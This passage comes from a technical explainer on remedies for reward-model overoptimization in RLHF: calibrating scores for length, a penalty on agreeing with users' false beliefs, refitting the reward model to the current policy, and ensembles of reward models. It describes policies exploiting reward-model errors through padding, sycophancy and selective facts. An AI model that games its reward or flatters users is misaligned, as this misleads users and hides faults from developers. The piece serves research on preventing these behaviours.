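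*Reward Bias Substitution* compares removing directions with post-hoc calibration, which estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. Two of the paper's authors also led the work on removing directions. The researchers applied both methods to five reward models, then used each model to pick the highest-scoring of 64 responses from a small chatbot.

Calibration lowered the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all responses. But that figure also reflects differences between prompts, while best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. On AlpacaEval, a set of general chatbot prompts, the responses chosen after calibration beat the original choices significantly more than half the time for two reward models and significantly less than half the time for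 two others. Removing the length direction brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models and improved the chosen responses for four. For the fifth, the new choices won only 46 percent of comparisons. The researchers did not tune calibration for each reward model, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

### Penalizing a named behavior

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and constrain the policy. Shapira and colleagues start from the optimized policy and look for the closest policy, in KL divergence, that agrees with users' false beliefs no more often than the base policy does. They prove that exactly one such policy exists and that a developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the score of every response that agrees with a false belief. For each prompt, the penalty is

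(1/s) · ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if this is negative. As before, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(s·r) among agreeing and correcting responses, and optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. The penalty cancels that factor exactly.

For example, suppose half the base policy's responses agree with the user and half correct the user. Agreeing responses score 0 or 2 equally often, and corrections always score 1. Both kinds average 1, but exponential weighting gives the most weight to the agreeing responses that score 2.

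| s | Share agreeing without the penalty | Penalty needed | Share agreeing with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.43 | 50% |
| 3 | 91% | 0.77 | 50% |

A penalty that works at one level of optimization pressure is too weak at a higher one. It also only keeps sycophancy from increasing, so a policy that was sycophantic half the time before training remains so.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average across all prompts with false beliefs. With this penalty, agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

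Both versions require the developer to name the behavior in advance. Someone must determine which users are mistaken, since penalizing all agreement would discourage the chatbot from confirming correct beliefs. Training also needs a detector for agreement, and optimization will favor agreeing responses that the detector misses. For example, a chatbot might endorse a false belief by selecting only the facts that support it, without saying that it agrees.

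Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a detector's sycophancy score from the reward and reduced sycophantic feedback under best-of-N. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, that experiment did not measure the quality of the selected responses. It is still unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

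### Refitting to the current policy

Much of the damage in earlier examples came from fitting the reward model to one distribution of responses and optimizing the policy into another. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) addresses this by periodically refitting the reward model as the policy changes. The method weights each existing comparison by how much more likely the current policy is to produce those two responses than the policy that originally generated them, so it needs no new human labels. In experiments on summarization and chatbot data, it produced better policies than standard RLHF.

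The quadratic example shows why this can help. The true reward was x − 0.25x², the reward model could fit only a straight line, and optimization moved the average of x to s times the line's slope. When the policy's average is m, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 − 0.5m. If the developer alternates small optimization steps with refits until nothing changes, then m = s(1 − 0.5m), so m = s/(1 + 0.5s).

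| s | Average x, fitted once | Gain in true reward | Average x, refitted | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 10 | −15 | 1.67 | 0.97 |

Refitting makes results slightly worse at low pressure but prevents disaster at high pressure. The optimization steps between refits have to be small, because at s = 4, optimizing fully before each refit would send the average of x from 0 to 4, then to −4, then to 12.

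The reward model is still a straight line in every row. Refitting changes the weight on each pair in the average KL divergence, and so changes which of the available reward functions is closest to the data. It doesn't add any functions to the set. Sometimes a better choice from the same set is enough. If length and accuracy are uncorrelated in the policy's own answers, refitting the length-only model to comparisons of those answers changes its weight from +0.3 to the correct −0.2. (AuxDPO takes a different approach for a policy of limited capacity, making the result less dependent on which pairs are common.)

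Refitting can't help with a feature like danger in the earlier example, where a polished style was worth 1, a dangerous recommendation was worth −1,000, and 1 in 500 polished answers was dangerous. A reward model that represents only style scores safe and dangerous polished answers equally, so optimization makes both more common in the same proportion. Since 1 in 500 polished answers is still dangerous, polished answers still win about 73 percent of comparisons with plain ones, and refitting gives polish nearly the same weight. Even if danger became more common for some other reason, that weight would stay positive until about 32 percent of polished answers were dangerous, at which point the average polished answer would be worth less than −300.

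Reweighting old comparisons also becomes inefficient as the policy moves away from them. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the effective number of comparisons shrinks by a factor of (1 + χ²)², where χ² is the divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty limits. In the quadratic example, 100,000 original comparisons are equivalent to about 2,900 when the average of x is 1.33, and only 34 when it is 2. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy avoids this loss, but people have to label them.

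### Combining several reward models

If separately trained reward models score the same response differently, at least one of them is wrong. Developers can combine several such models into an ensemble and treat disagreement among them as a warning. They can then optimize the average of the models' scores, or the lowest score, which is high only if every model scores the response highly.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models that differed only in random seed. Models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data scored the responses of optimized policies quite differently. Ensembles reduced overoptimization, especially when their members differed in pretraining seed and not just fine-tuning seed, but the policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that a language-model judge preferred the ensemble's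 policies under best-of-N, but the tendency to produce longer summaries persisted.

Ensembles reduce only the errors that differ between members. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, each with a variance of 1. One reward model then has an error variance of 2, the average of five has 1.2, and the average of a hundred has 1.01. Disagreement between members gives no information about the shared part.

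An omitted feature produces this shared error. Three length-only reward models trained on the same comparisons might give length weights of 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32. Adding five units of padding would then raise their scores by 1.4 to 1.6 while lowering the true reward by 1, so even using the lowest of the three scores would reward padding. More comparisons would bring the weights closer together without correcting the error, much as a Bayesian posterior can narrow around a wrong answer.

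Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is more informative when the comparisons leave a weight undetermined. For example, Christian and colleagues traced value differences between reward models to the starting network. An ensemble built on both Gemma and Llama could expose these differences, while one built only on Gemma might not. Disagreement between models also differs from disagreement between people, which distributional preference learning tries to detect. Every model in an ensemble can agree on a score that averages over a deeply divided population.

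Later work has reduced the compute that ensembles need but has not removed this limit. In *WARM* (2024), Ramé and colleagues average the members' parameters into a single reward model, so scoring a response takes no more compute than it would with one member. Averaging the parameters gives no more protection against a mistake that every member makes than averaging the scores does.

| Remedy | What the developer needs to know | What remains |
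|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a feature from the score | Which feature is unwanted, and how it correlates with others in the base policy | Weights on other proxies; any real information the feature carried is lost |
| Removing an internal direction | Examples that differ only in the unwanted feature | Biases whose correction depends on context, such as sycophancy |
| Agreement penalty | Which users are mistaken, and which responses agree with them | The base policy's own sycophancy, agreement the detector misses, and every behavior nobody named |
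| Off-policy correction | The probability of each response under the old and current policies | Features the reward model cannot represent, and regions with few comparisons |
| Ensemble | How to train members that make different errors | Every error the members share, including those from omitted features |
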